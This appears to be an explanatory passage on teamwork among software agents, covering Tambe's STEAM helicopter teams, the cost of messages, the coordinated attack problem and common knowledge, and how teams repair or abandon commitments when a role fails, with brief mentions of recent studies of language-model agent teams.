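The globally optimal escort could sometimes fulfil its duty without sending a message. When observability was high, it waited one step after destroying the radar and watched how far the transport moved. It could not see directly how the transport was flying, but could work it out from the change in position. A transport that had seen the radar destroyed would speed up, so the escort sent the message only if the transport was still moving slowly. Pynadath and Tambe's search program found this strategy by trying every policy; they had not programmed it in.

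STEAM can't do this because its agents decide whether to send a message only when they first learn that the goal has ended. The locally optimal policy has the same limitation, but it rarely mattered in this test. The globally optimal policy earned only 0.011 more on average, and at most 0.120 more. Finding it always took more than 150 minutes, whereas finding the locally optimal policy took under 5 seconds and applying STEAM's rule takes a single comparison.

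### Why the best policy is so hard to find

The search took so long because the number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the length of the mission. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. Four of these classes matter here:

- *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size.
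- *NP* contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, although finding one may take much longer.
- *PSPACE* contains the problems that need only a moderate amount of memory. The known methods for the hardest of them take exponential time, which means that each small increase in size multiplies the time.
- *NEXP* contains problems for which even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. Finding one for the hardest of them probably takes doubly exponential time.

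In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013; first published in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that planning for a team whose members see different things and cannot exchange messages is among the hardest problems in NEXP, even with only two agents. P and NEXP are provably different, so no method can solve all such problems quickly. Planning for one agent with an incomplete view of the world is only in PSPACE.

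The proof uses a tiling puzzle that shows where the difficulty comes from. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen position on an enormous grid and has to name a tile for it. The tiles must match along the shared edge if the positions are neighbours, and be identical if the positions are the same. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so to be certain of success they must agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole grid, even though they will use at most two squares of it. Similarly, the members of a silent team need a plan that fits together for every combination of things they might separately see.

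Pynadath and Tambe extended this result to teams that can communicate. Each entry in their table is the class whose hardest problems are as hard as finding the best policy:

| | Each agent sees everything | The agents see everything between them | Something is hidden from all of them | The agents see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
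| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

The problem is much easier when messages are free, because the agents can tell each other everything they see. Pynadath and Tambe proved that no other way of communicating does better. The team can then plan as if it were a single agent. If every agent already sees everything, or if none sees anything, they have nothing to tell each other, so the cost of messages makes no difference.

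The escort and the transport face the hardest kind of case in the table, because messages have a cost and neither pilot knows where the radar is until the escort reaches it. The table describes only how hard it is to find the best policy, not how well a team will do with it. For example, switching off every sensor would move a team's problem from NEXP to NP, but the team would perform worse.

These are also worst cases, and some teams have an easier problem. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011; first published in 2004), the problem falls from NEXP to NP if the agents together see everything and no agent affects what happens to another or what another sees. The two helicopters do not meet the second condition, because the escort makes it safe for the transport to fly higher.

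The locally optimal policy avoids most of the search, but in general its running time still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Marcotte, Wang and colleagues, who work on robots with limited wireless bandwidth, point out that most methods that directly predict a message's effect on the team's reward can handle only a few agents, states and actions. For a company of eight helicopters, a rough rule like STEAM's may be the only practical choice.

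### Teams in which everyone can speak

The losses in the escort test come from one very small mission. It has two agents, only one of which can send messages, and it has just one message to send, about one success. Messages always arrive, and the designer knows every probability and reward. Pynadath and Tambe expected the policies to keep their ranking in missions with more decisions, and the inflexible ones to lose more, but they didn't test this. They acknowledged that designers often won't have such a complete model.

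Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, studied what changes when both agents can start an exchange. They classed Tambe's rule among the "myopic" approaches, in which an agent decides as if now were the only chance to communicate. In the basic version they analysed, the agent also assumes that the others will never start an exchange.

They illustrate the problem with Alice, who goes shopping for ingredients while Bob starts cooking. If Bob reasons in the basic way, he will keep phoning to ask whether the shop had everything. In real life he doesn't, because he knows Alice would phone if something had gone wrong. He takes her silence to mean the plan is still good. The drivers in the convoy relied on the same reasoning.

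In a numerical example from Becker and colleagues, two robots explore a planet, and the team earns an extra 10 points if they collect the same kind of rock. The first robot finds kind A or kind B with equal probability, and the second is already on its way to a site with kind A. The second robot needs to change course only if the first finds B, so a message reporting B is worth 10 points, and the first robot will send one if the penalty for communicating is below 10. The second robot doesn't know what the first has found, so for it the expected value of an exchange is only 5 points, and it will start one if the penalty is below 5. Half of these exchanges are unnecessary because the first robot has found A, and in the other half it would have reported B anyway.

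As a result, the team can do better when messages cost more. At a cost of 4.5, the robots always communicate, and the team can expect 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 points. At a cost of 5, the second robot stops asking, so the robots communicate only when the first finds B, and the team can expect 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 points. The escort test could not reveal this kind of waste because the transport had no way to ask.

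Becker and colleagues corrected both errors by having each agent consider when the others would communicate and whether it would be better to wait. They tested this on a larger problem with exploring robots and on a problem with two satellites that earn more reward by scanning the same place at the same time. In both, the basic method communicated too much and the corrected one earned more reward, except when messages carried no penalty or were never worth sending. Neither test included STEAM, but they show that the kind of excess communication Pynadath and Tambe found in it is not limited to helicopter teams.

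### The same calculation for language-model agents

Designers of teams built on large language models face the same choice. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) deals with such agents working together in physical surroundings, and uses a model much like Pynadath and Tambe's. In this model, sending a message takes time, during which the agent cannot move or pick anything up. Messages also arrive one step late, a delay that the escort test left out.

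*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) examines pairs of agents in which one has a broad view of the task and sends short messages to the other, which carries it out. It defines the value of a message as the improvement in the receiver's next step minus a "protocol tax", the burden that the exchange creates. In its experiments, messages helped when the receiver's view lacked useful information. When the receiver already had what it needed, the effect depended on how it took in the message. A message can therefore arrive with the right information and still fail, because a language model may not act on it. STEAM's rule has no term for this because a STEAM agent always updates its team state when it receives a valid report.

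*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) compared programming teams built on three models of different strength, in which every agent could message any other. With minimal instructions, all three teams sent between 7 and 9 messages per task, but the strongest wrote 3.4 times as much text as the weakest. When the teams communicated more, the scores of the two stronger teams did not change beyond chance variation, and the weakest team lost between 4.4 and 7.1 points. Most of the messages were reports from workers to a lead agent that would receive the outcome of their work anyway. τ was close to zero for those reports, so by Tambe's rule the workers should not have sent them.

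## A lost radio message: whether a team can reach mutual belief

The calculations about when to send a message mostly assumed that any message sent would arrive. In the ninth failure on Tambe's list, however, two companies of helicopter pilots were accidentally sharing radio channels. The interference wiped out one commander's first message, and that commander's company waited indefinitely.

To deal with lost messages, STEAM's starting protocol has the leader repeat an unanswered request. The team stops waiting once a request and the replies get through. But Tambe acknowledged that reaching mutual belief over an uncertain channel is a much harder problem, and left it to future work.

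Repetition isn't enough to establish mutual belief. Suppose a commander has to repeat a request to one pilot before it receives a confirmation. The commander now knows that the pilot has agreed, but the pilot doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived. If the pilot hears nothing more, the commander may have received the confirmation, or it may have repeated the request again, only for that message to be blocked too.

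In a larger company the members confirm in turn, so the last has already heard from everyone else and can start as soon as it broadcasts its own reply. If interference blocks that reply, that pilot flies off while the others wait, as in the third failure on the list, until another exchange gets through.

### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the same difficulty in 1978 as the *coordinated attack problem*. Halpern and Moses (1990) analysed it using a logic of knowledge in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross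 the valley and may get lost or captured. On this night he gets through every time.

| Message that arrives | What the receiver now knows | What the sender doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B: "Let's attack at dawn" | B knows A's plan | Whether B has received the plan |
| 2. B to A: "I got your message" | A knows that B knows the plan | Whether A has received the reply |
| 3. A to B: "I got your reply" | B knows that A knows that B knows the plan | Whether B has received message 3 |

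Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, and its sender is always left wondering whether it arrived.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some procedure did guarantee one after five deliveries. The sender of the fifth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other general must attack even if the fifth message never comes. Four deliveries would therefore have been enough. The same argument reduces four to three, and eventually to none. But with no deliveries B has never heard of the plan, so no such procedure exists.

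Halpern and Moses derived this from a more general theorem about common knowledge, which is like mutual belief except that every level is knowledge and so has to be true. The theorem makes two assumptions about the channel:

- At any moment, it is possible that no further messages will arrive.
- An agent that has received nothing for a while cannot rule out that the others have received nothing either.

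Halpern and Moses proved that communication can never create common knowledge on a channel that may lose messages. If a fact is common knowledge at some moment, it would have been common knowledge then even if no message had arrived. They also proved that if generals are guaranteed to attack only together, they must have common knowledge of the attack when it begins. These generals would not attack if no messages arrived, so they can never attack at all.

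Dropping the requirement that the generals attack at the same time doesn't help, because no procedure can guarantee even that the second general will attack *eventually*. The generals can still have a high probability of success. If each messenger gets through nine times in ten, independently of the others, A could send three and attack regardless. B would then fail to hear of the plan, leaving A to attack alone, only once in 1,000 times.

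Real generals would probably accept those odds, as Halpern and Moses suggested. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argued that if a model rules out an attack that would be rational, one of its assumptions must be wrong. He rejected the assumption that the agents have common knowledge of their own rationality.

Uncertain timing can block common knowledge even if every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or one second, and the agents have no shared clock. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell when the sender began waiting, so it needs another second to be sure that the sender is sure. Every further level of certainty takes more time, so the agents never reach common knowledge. They could reach it if they knew that every message took exactly one second. The GRATE* agents on the electricity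 network had both a shared clock and a known delay, so Jennings had assumed conditions that make full mutual belief possible.

### Mutual belief that may be wrong

Joint-intention theory requires mutual belief, which is easier to reach than common knowledge because beliefs can be false. Halpern and Moses describe "eager" agents, which treat a message as common knowledge as soon as they send or receive it. If every message arrives within a second, such agents are wrong for at most a second. STEAM pilots are eager because a pilot that broadcasts the end of a flight plan updates its team state without waiting for a reply. If the broadcast fails, the pilot may go on believing that the company has dropped the plan until it gets evidence to the contrary.

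The theorem therefore leaves room for teams that believe they agree, and usually do. It rules out a procedure that makes certain of it.

This also bears on Lewis's attempt to ground the infinite levels in a finite basis that gives everyone *reasons* to believe. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, defend that approach using a puzzle in which two people look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Each knows that both of them can misjudge the height slightly. One may therefore think it possible that the other sees a slightly shorter mast, and thinks it possible that the first sees a shorter one still. After enough steps the imagined height falls below 100 cm, so the two lack common knowledge that the mast is over 100 cm, although this is in plain view. They still have reasons to believe it at every level, because a person can have good reason to believe something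 without being able to rule out the opposite. A radio that nearly always works would seem to give a team such reasons, but it would not give the two generals the guarantee they wanted.

### Expiry dates

Levesque and colleagues knew of the coordinated attack problem but avoided it by assuming that a team can always reach the correct mutual belief. They also set aside the case in which a member discovers that it can't tell the others what has happened to the goal, for example because communication has become impossible.

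The definition fails in that case. A member who learns that the goal is impossible can't aim to make this mutually believed if she is convinced it never will be. She then has no weak goal, and by Kautz's reasoning the team never had a joint commitment.

In a footnote, the 1990 paper offers a way out by writing an expiry date or an unresolvable disagreement into the irrelevance condition, *q*. Either way, the members are free of the commitment only once they *mutually* believe *q* is false.

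This doesn't help with a disagreement when the channel is bad. To establish that they disagree and can't settle it, the members would need the same kind of messages they need to establish that the goal is impossible.

An expiry time works better. Halpern and Moses point out that if everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Nobody has to send a message, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the two drivers agree before setting off that their convoy ends at six, both are free of the commitment at six, even if they have lost sight of each other and their phones are dead.

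This arrangement has several drawbacks. If A discovers at four that she is lost and can't tell B, he may follow her for two more hours. The commitment lapses at six even if the journey is going well, unless they have extended it. Extending it requires messages, and B may agree to carry on until seven without knowing whether A received his answer. The drivers also have to agree on when the commitment will end while they can still communicate reliably. Unless their clocks match exactly, one of them will consider it over slightly before the other does.

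The expiry date doesn't fully repair the definition either. It prevents the duty to inform from lasting forever, but if A is convinced at four that she can never make her discovery mutually believed, she has no weak goal from four until six.

### Joint behavior without common belief

In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) questioned whether a team needs to share its beliefs at a single moment. In their example, General Y finds an enemy camp that she is too weak to attack. She knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day, but she has to leave before then. As all generals are trained to do, she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she hears a false report that the enemy has captured Z. At noon Z arrives, learns of the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

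The two generals defeated the enemy together, but they never had a common belief about what they were doing. Until noon Z didn't know that there was an enemy, and from 11:30 Y thought that Z would never come. But each had the right beliefs when acting. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack, and that when he did he would believe she had set them. When Z attacked, he had matching beliefs about Y.

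Friedenberg and Halpern defined two weaker forms of common belief to describe this. *Time-stamped common belief* considers each agent's beliefs at one chosen time, which can differ between agents. Here it is the laying of the traps for Y and the attack for Z. *Action-stamped common belief* allows an agent to act more than once, as when Y sets one group of traps to the south and a second to the west. In words:

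```
E(ψ)  =  whenever a member acts for the group, it believes ψ
C(ψ)  =  E(ψ) ∧ E(E(ψ)) ∧ E(E(E(ψ))) ∧ ...
```

C(ψ) is action-stamped common belief in ψ. It has infinitely many levels, like ordinary common belief, but they concern only the moments when somebody is acting.

Friedenberg and Halpern argued that joint behavior requires action-stamped common belief. They started with an example in which two crooks rob the same bank on the same day, each unaware of the other. Each knows how to disable only half the alarms, and by luck they disable different halves. This isn't joint behavior, because neither relied on the other. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore required that whenever a member acts for the group, it must believe that all the members do their parts whenever they are supposed to. They proved that if a group always meets this requirement, its members have action-stamped common belief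 that everyone does their part. They also proved the converse.

In this sense, action-stamped common belief is necessary and sufficient for joint behavior. The sense is limited because they did not define joint behavior and left open whether it also needs shared intentions. The proofs work equally well for any other statement that members believe whenever they act. If the requirement holds in every situation the members consider possible, the higher levels of belief follow automatically. The result is therefore convincing only if the requirement is a good one.

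It leaves little room for doubt, so a general who thinks his messenger may not get through does not believe that his partner will attack. Friedenberg and Halpern say that generals without prior training could still succeed if Y sent a messenger to Z and delivery were reliable. They accept that members who must act at the same time still need ordinary common belief, so their result helps teams whose members act at different times but does not solve the coordinated attack problem.

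Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) reached a similar position for knowledge in *Common Knowledge, Regained*. In their example, one general sends an emissary to another at about noon, and both must start preparing at least an hour before a sundown attack. The emissary is sure to arrive but may take one or two hours, and the generals have no accurate clocks. The first can begin preparing when she sends him and the second when he arrives, because each then knows what the other knows or will know. This solves the timing problem, but it too depends on the emissary getting through.

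### A weaker rule for dropping a commitment

Friedenberg and Halpern's idea suggests a weaker rule for dropping a joint commitment, though they did not rewrite the rule themselves. The 1990 definition requires mutual belief across the whole team. If beliefs matter only when somebody acts, a member who learns that the goal has ended would only need to reach each teammate before that teammate next acts on the goal, and could skip any teammate who has no more to do. General Y thinks at 11:30 that Z is a prisoner and will never act, so she would have nobody left to inform. Under the 1990 definition, she would have to keep trying to reach mutual belief with him.

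How much this helps depends on the task. Scouts and the helicopters waiting behind them act in turn, so there may be time to get a message through. The drivers in a convoy act continuously, so any delay in telling B leaves him following A for longer than he should. At least one message has to arrive under either rule.

A robot built on the stricter theory might also refuse useful work. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine rescuers who enter a collapsed building and secure it so that a robot can remove the roof. They expect the robot within three hours, but it takes eight. By then it can't rule out that they have given up on it, so it lacks common belief in the plan. If it insisted on common belief, everyone inside would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. Under the action-stamped version, the robot needs only to believe that when the rescuers did their part, they expected it to come.

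### What engineers accept instead

Designers usually settle for a few levels of belief. How many they need depends on how much harm a mistake at each level would do. Suppose driver A tells B that she is lost. Once B gets the message, he stops following her, which prevents most of the possible harm. If he acknowledges it, A can stop trying to tell him. If his acknowledgment doesn't arrive, she sends one more message. Higher levels hardly matter here, but they matter to the two generals because doubt at any level could leave one of them attacking alone.

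If no answer comes, an agent can use a time limit to decide when to stop waiting. The limit Jennings set on his monitor's watch over the electricity network worked like an expiry date, although it could also have ended a watch that was still useful. When the time runs out, the agent still doesn't know whether its message failed to arrive, the reply is late or the teammate has crashed.

That ambiguity has a theoretical counterpart. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recalls that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in a group if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one member may crash. Practical procedures therefore assume "partial synchrony", meaning roughly that delays eventually stay within some limit, though the agents may not know what the limit is or when it will begin to hold.

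Teams of language-model agents have the same trouble with faulty messages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports 29,000 runs in which researchers deliberately introduced faults into the messages between agents. Of the resulting failures, 21 per cent gave no immediate signal, so nothing at first prompted a retry. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53 per cent of their tasks, compared with about 3 per cent for teams that worked in sequence or under a hierarchy. The flat teams did better because information could still reach an agent by another path, whereas repeating a request on a jammed radio channel helps only if the interference passes.

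## A crashed scout: how role failure ends or repairs a team's commitment

Repeating a request does not help if the teammate who should answer is dead. In the October 1995 exercise, a helicopter company halted at its holding point while a single scout flew ahead to check the battle position. The scout crashed into a hillside. The other pilots had instructions to move up once the scout reported, so they waited at the holding point indefinitely.

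This is failure 2 on the list that Tambe published in 1997. Three more of the nine failures on that list happened because nobody was performing some part of the plan:

- *Failure 4.* Only a scout reached the holding point, because all the other helicopters had crashed or fallen to enemy fire. The scout checked the battle position anyway, then waited for its non-existent company to move up.
- *Failure 5.* The orders gave the scouting role to nobody. The company flew to the holding point and waited for a report that no pilot was going to make.
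- *Failure 8.* Every pilot ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that its mission was over.

The duty to inform doesn't prevent such failures. The crashed scout had no way to report, and in failure 5 no pilot had a discovery to report. The drivers in the convoy could take silence to mean that their partner was still committed, but a company that reasons the same way will keep waiting for a crashed scout.

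Even if the others see the crash, they still have to work out what it means for their commitment. As Tambe read joint-intention theory in 1996, a joint commitment dissolves automatically once the team knows that one member has dropped the goal. He thought this was often the wrong response. If a company of eight helicopters loses one in a fight, the other seven would waste their effort so far by abandoning the mission. He therefore made the end of the commitment depend on whether the lost member's role was critical.

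### Three constraints on roles

To judge whether a role is critical, a STEAM agent needs to know how the roles in a team operator (a plan step for a whole team or subteam) contribute to its success. The designer supplies this information as *role-monitoring constraints*. There are three basic kinds:

```
AND-combination     OP ⇔ (r1 ∧ r2 ∧ ... ∧ rn)
OR-combination      OP ⇔ (r1 ∨ r2 ∨ ... ∨ rn)
Role dependency     ri ⇒ rj
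```

Here OP means that the team operator succeeds, and *r1* means that member or subteam 1 performs its role. The sign ⇔ means "exactly when", and ⇒ means "only if".

- In an *AND-combination*, the operator needs every role. *Wait-while-battle-position-scouted* combines the scouts' role with the role of the helicopters that wait, and is pointless without either.
- In an *OR-combination*, one role is enough. The company can carry on with *engage*, the attack itself, as long as at least one pilot can fight.
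- In a *role dependency*, member *i* can perform its role only if member *j* performs its own. A pilot that has to trail another helicopter in formation depends on that helicopter.

Designers can combine these constraints, as in Tambe's example (i ∨ j) ∧ k, where each letter now means that the member performs its role. Suppose *i* and *j* are scouts and *k* is the subteam that waits for them. If one scout crashes, the other can still check the battle position, so the formula remains true. If *k* fails, the formula is false whatever the scouts do, so only *k* is critical at first. Once *j* has crashed, the formula reduces to i ∧ k, and *i* becomes critical too.

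His other combination is (i ∨ j) ∧ (i ⇒ j). The left half looks as though the team could lose either member, but the right half makes *i* depend on *j*:

| *i* performs | *j* performs | i ∨ j | i ⇒ j | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | true |
| no | yes | true | true | true |
| yes | no | true | false | false |
| no | no | false | true | false |

The last column is the same as the column for *j*, so the formula reduces to *j*. If *j* fails, the operator is unachievable because *i* can't perform without *j*, but *j* can carry on alone if *i* fails.

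In both examples, one role's failure is enough to make the team operator unachievable. Tambe calls this a *critical role failure*.

The 1996 version of the system used a simpler test. Each pilot compared the condition for completing the team operator with the condition for completing the lost member's role. If they were identical, that member alone had been responsible for the result. The test correctly marks the scout as critical, because the waiting ends when somebody has scouted the battle position. But Tambe later found that it could handle only one specialist per team operator. It would presumably also have missed failure 4, since the waiting helicopters do not help scout the position and would never count as critical.

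### How the others find out

STEAM agents check the constraints when they learn that a teammate's ability to perform its role has changed. They can learn this in four ways:

- *Observation.* If pilots see that a helicopter has been destroyed, they infer that it can't perform its role. They don't need to follow its plan in detail, only to judge whether it still intends to do its part and can. In simulated soccer this is harder, because a player who isn't running to receive a pass looks much like one who is about to.
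- *Messages.* A pilot that can't do its part may send a threat message. A pilot that announces a new role also lets the others infer that nobody may be performing its old one.
- *An unassigned role.* If the plan names nobody for a role, every agent infers that nobody will perform it. This covers failure 5.
- *A subteam with no able member.* If every member of a subteam is incapable of its role, the subteam as a whole is incapable too.

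An unassigned role is the easiest failure to detect, because each pilot can find it in its own copy of the orders. A crash is harder to detect if it happens out of sight. *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (2005) points out that transport helicopters may not see a scout fail, in which case they may never replace the scout or never set off. The constraints would not have saved the company in failure 2 if the hillside had hidden the crash and the pilots had no other evidence of it.

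The OR-combination in failure 8 also requires a lot of evidence. No pilot can see how much ammunition the others have left, so the company can infer that *engage* is unachievable only if its members report running out. But STEAM agents weigh each message against its cost, and they assume that in an OR-combination, the larger the team, the less likely one member's failure is to threaten the joint intention. In a company of eight, the first few pilots to run out might therefore decide not to report it. If the last pilot then runs out, it may still think that the others can fight. Tambe reports that STEAM used the pilots' messages to deal with this failure, so the costs he set must have led them to send enough.

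### Repair as a joint intention

The pseudo-code for STEAM takes an agent from a lost teammate to a decision in the following steps:

1. *Check.* The agent learns that a teammate can no longer perform its role, and evaluates the constraints of the current team operator.
2. *Judge.* If the constraints can no longer be satisfied, the agent marks the operator as unachievable.
3. *End.* The joint intention to carry out the operator is over.
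4. *Repair.* The team starts a new team operator called *repair*, which takes as its input the failed operator and the cause of the failure.

*Repair* is itself a joint intention, because the failure of a team operator affects everyone committed to it. All the rules about joint intentions therefore apply to repair. A pilot has to tell the others if it finds a solution, or if it discovers that no solution exists or that the company no longer needs one.

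In the 1996 version, each pilot ran a special recovery procedure on its own. A pilot that could fill the critical role announced that it was taking over, and the others waited for that announcement. If a pilot waited too long, it concluded that the damage could not be repaired. Since each pilot waited separately, one could have given up while another was still waiting for a volunteer. When repair is a joint intention, the team also has to agree to give up.

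One detail of the pseudo-code weakens this. A pilot that sees a tank on the route considers broadcasting that the flight plan has ended, but a pilot that works out from a teammate's crash that an operator is unachievable only updates its own record. This is harmless if everyone saw the crash, but if only one pilot did, the others may first hear about the problem when that pilot tries to organise the repair or announces a substitute.

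What the agents do during a repair depends on what went wrong. If an event such as an enemy tank ended the operator, they follow instructions written for that kind of event. If a role has failed, they first work out which of three kinds of failure has occurred:

| Diagnosis | What has happened | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical role failure | The loss of a single role has made the operator unachievable | Find a substitute for that role |
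| Pure role dependency failure | One member can't perform because the member it depended on has failed, but the operator can continue | The disabled member finds somebody else to depend on |
| All roles failed | No member is performing its role | Give up, because no repair is possible |

Jennings's GRATE* teams on the electricity network could reschedule a late task, but they had no procedure for replacing a member that had failed. Tambe took the idea of handling unfilled roles from SharedPlans, the alternative theory of collaboration. In that theory, if a team has not settled who will do a task, all its members intend that somebody should. One of them may therefore volunteer, or persuade or order another to do it.

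### Four steps to a substitute

After a critical role failure, STEAM agents look for a substitute as follows:

1. *Find candidates.* Each member compares its own capabilities, and those of other members and subteams, with what the role requires. Whoever caused the failure is not a candidate.
2. *Exclude those with critical commitments.* A candidate is out if the team already depends on its present role, for example because that role is part of an AND-combination or because all the other members depend on it.
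3. *Announce.* A remaining candidate volunteers, or a leader volunteers its subteam. Filling the role achieves the joint intention to repair, so the volunteer has to tell the whole team.
4. *Drop old roles.* The substitute deletes any old roles and commitments that conflict with the new one.

One example is failure 5 in a company that has split into two subteams. The company arrives at the holding point and begins *wait-while-battle-position-scouted*. The orders name no scouts, so every pilot infers that nobody will perform the scouting role. Because the operator is an AND-combination, this is a critical role failure, and the company starts a repair.

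One of the subteams is capable of scouting. Its leader finds that it has no critical commitment elsewhere and announces that the subteam will scout. Its members delete their commitment to wait with the others. The company then restarts the same operator, this time with a subteam in each role.

The second step, read literally, would have ruled out this volunteer. The subteam was already one of the waiting groups in an AND-combination, and Tambe's text says that such a participant's responsibilities are critical. One of his sample rules avoids the problem by treating a member's failure in an AND-combination as critical only if no other member is performing the same role. With two subteams waiting, the company can spare one. If the whole company had been a single subteam, sending it to scout would have filled the scouting role but left nobody to wait.

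The four steps don't include a way to choose between two volunteers. If both subteams can scout and both can leave, their leaders might announce at the same moment.

### When no one can take over

The crashed scout in failure 2 causes the same kind of critical role failure, but Tambe reports in the 1997 paper that this one could not be repaired. He doesn't say why. Presumably none of the remaining pilots could scout, since he had earlier explained that scouting depends on a pilot's training.

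His 1996 paper describes a version of the crash that the company can survive. Five helicopters, Cheetah41 to Cheetah45, are on a mission. Cheetah41, which is both the commander and the scout, crashes on its way to the battle position. Cheetah43 is also trained to scout, so it announces that it is taking over, and the company resumes the operator. Cheetah42, the next in the chain of command, then becomes commander. Different helicopters can take over different roles from Cheetah41. The pilots fill the critical role first and then consider Cheetah41's other roles, because a role that doesn't matter now may become critical later in the mission.

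If no substitute exists, *repair* is itself unachievable. The company then starts another team operator, *complete-failure*, which for these helicopters means returning to home base. In failure 2, the sequence is as follows:

1. The pilots at the holding point learn that the scout has crashed.
2. The AND-combination is now false, so the joint intention to wait for the scout's report ends.
3. The company starts a repair and looks for another scout.
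4. No pilot qualifies, so the repair is unachievable.
5. The company starts *complete-failure* and flies home.

The mission has still failed, but the helicopters no longer hover forever at the holding point. *Complete-failure* is a team operator so that no pilot takes such a drastic step without consulting the others. This guards against a repeat of failure 1, in which the commander flew home alone.

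The lone scout in failure 4 reaches the same conclusion in the opposite situation. It can still scout, but nobody is left to wait and then move up. It can't take over the waiting role because its own role is critical, so the repair fails and the scout goes home instead of waiting for its company.

In failure 8, the company still has all its helicopters, but none can fight. *Engage* is an OR-combination, so it would have remained achievable if only one pilot had lost firepower. Once the last pilot runs out of firepower, every role has failed and nobody can substitute, so the company returns to base.

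A subteam can go through the same procedure by itself. If a scouting subteam loses a member, it first looks for a substitute among its remaining members and sends messages about the repair only to them. The loss affects the whole company only if the subteam finds no substitute. The subteam then infers that it can't perform its role for the company, and the company treats this as a role failure and checks its own constraints in the same way.

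### A lost formation leader

Flying in formation, which Tambe calls *travelling*, is an OR-combination, but all the other pilots depend on the lead helicopter. The constraint therefore has the same form as (i ∨ j) ∧ (i ⇒ j), with more followers, and reduces to the leader's role. The company can lose every follower and still be travelling, which is how a single scout could arrive at the holding point in failure 4. If the leader crashes, none of the followers can perform their roles, and the operator is unachievable even though they can all still fly.

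The repair is easy in this case because every pilot can lead a formation and no follower's role is critical. One pilot announces that it is the new leader, and the others follow it. Tambe also experimented with letting the agents learn from such repairs. After working through the general rules once, a pilot learned a specific rule for taking over the lead and announcing this when the leader crashes. It could then respond to a routine loss without repeating all the reasoning, and use the general rules for unfamiliar losses.

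Losing a helicopter in the middle of the formation is less serious. If it crashes, only the pilot trailing it has a problem, and that pilot can follow another helicopter instead. The team operator continues, so the company doesn't need a new joint intention.

### What the designer has to get right

This procedure depends on correct constraints. If a designer described *engage* as an AND-combination, the first pilot to run out of ammunition could cause a critical role failure, and the company might break off an attack that the others could have finished. If the wait at the holding point were described as an OR-combination, losing the only scout would leave the formula true, and the company would wait forever, as it did in 1995.

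Tambe reports that STEAM handled all nine failures on his list, but he designed it after seeing them. His results show that the three kinds of constraint can express these cases. They are weaker evidence of how well a designer would choose constraints for a failure that nobody had yet seen. Most of the evidence also comes from the helicopter teams, since the soccer players made little use of these rules.

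The constraints also treat a role as either performed or not performed. An OR-combination is equally true for a company with eight fully armed helicopters and for one with a single missile left between them, although a sensible commander would probably withdraw the second company. Capabilities can also vary by degree. In *Allocating Roles in Extreme Teams*, Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues (2004) give the example of fire fighters, who can all put out a fire but will do so sooner if they are closer to it. STEAM's first step requires only that a candidate match the role, so it would treat distant and nearby fire fighters as equally good substitutes unless the designer wrote distance into the requirements.

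### When a replacement costs too much

Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2002), in *R-COM-MTDP*, wrote STEAM's rule for replacing a failed teammate as a formula. An agent in role R takes over the failed role F only if

```
Criticality(F) − Criticality(R)  >  0
```

A role's criticality is 1 if the team's task would fail without it, and 0 otherwise. The difference is positive only when the failed role is critical and the agent's present role is not.

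If both roles are critical, the difference is zero and the agent stays where it is. This makes sense when the roles are equally important, because moving would only exchange one failure for another, but critical roles can differ in importance. Suppose the only other pilot trained to scout is keeping watch with a partner, and the lookout would end if it left. That might be a small inconvenience, but without a scout the mission ends. Because the rule treats the two losses as equal, the pilot stays on lookout and the company goes home.

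The formula also leaves out the penalty for changing roles. To measure how much this matters, Nair and colleagues extended the mathematical model that Pynadath and Tambe had used for the escort and the transport, adding roles and a penalty for taking them on. In their test, two scouts and two transports must fly a path with four waypoints. A scout makes the stretch it has flown safe for the others, and any helicopter can fail at a point that no scout has cleared. The transports wait at the start until a scout has reached the end. If a scout fails, a transport can take its place, but it incurs a penalty and can't change back. The team earns more the more helicopters arrive safely and the earlier they arrive.

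Nair and colleagues varied the price of a replacement from 0 to 20 and the chance of failure from 0 to 0.18, which gave 210 versions of the mission. For each version, they compared several policies with the best possible one:

- *Always replace.* A transport replaces every scout that fails.
- *Never replace.* The transports keep their role whatever happens.
- *STEAM.* A transport replaces a scout only if no other scout is left, because only the last scout is critical.
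- *Locally optimal.* On learning that a scout has failed, a transport works out whether replacing it at that moment would bring the team more reward than it costs.

Always replacing the crashed scout did much worse than the other policies. STEAM did better than never replacing it in most versions, but worse in those where a transport that took over as scout gave up a lot and was also fairly likely to be lost.

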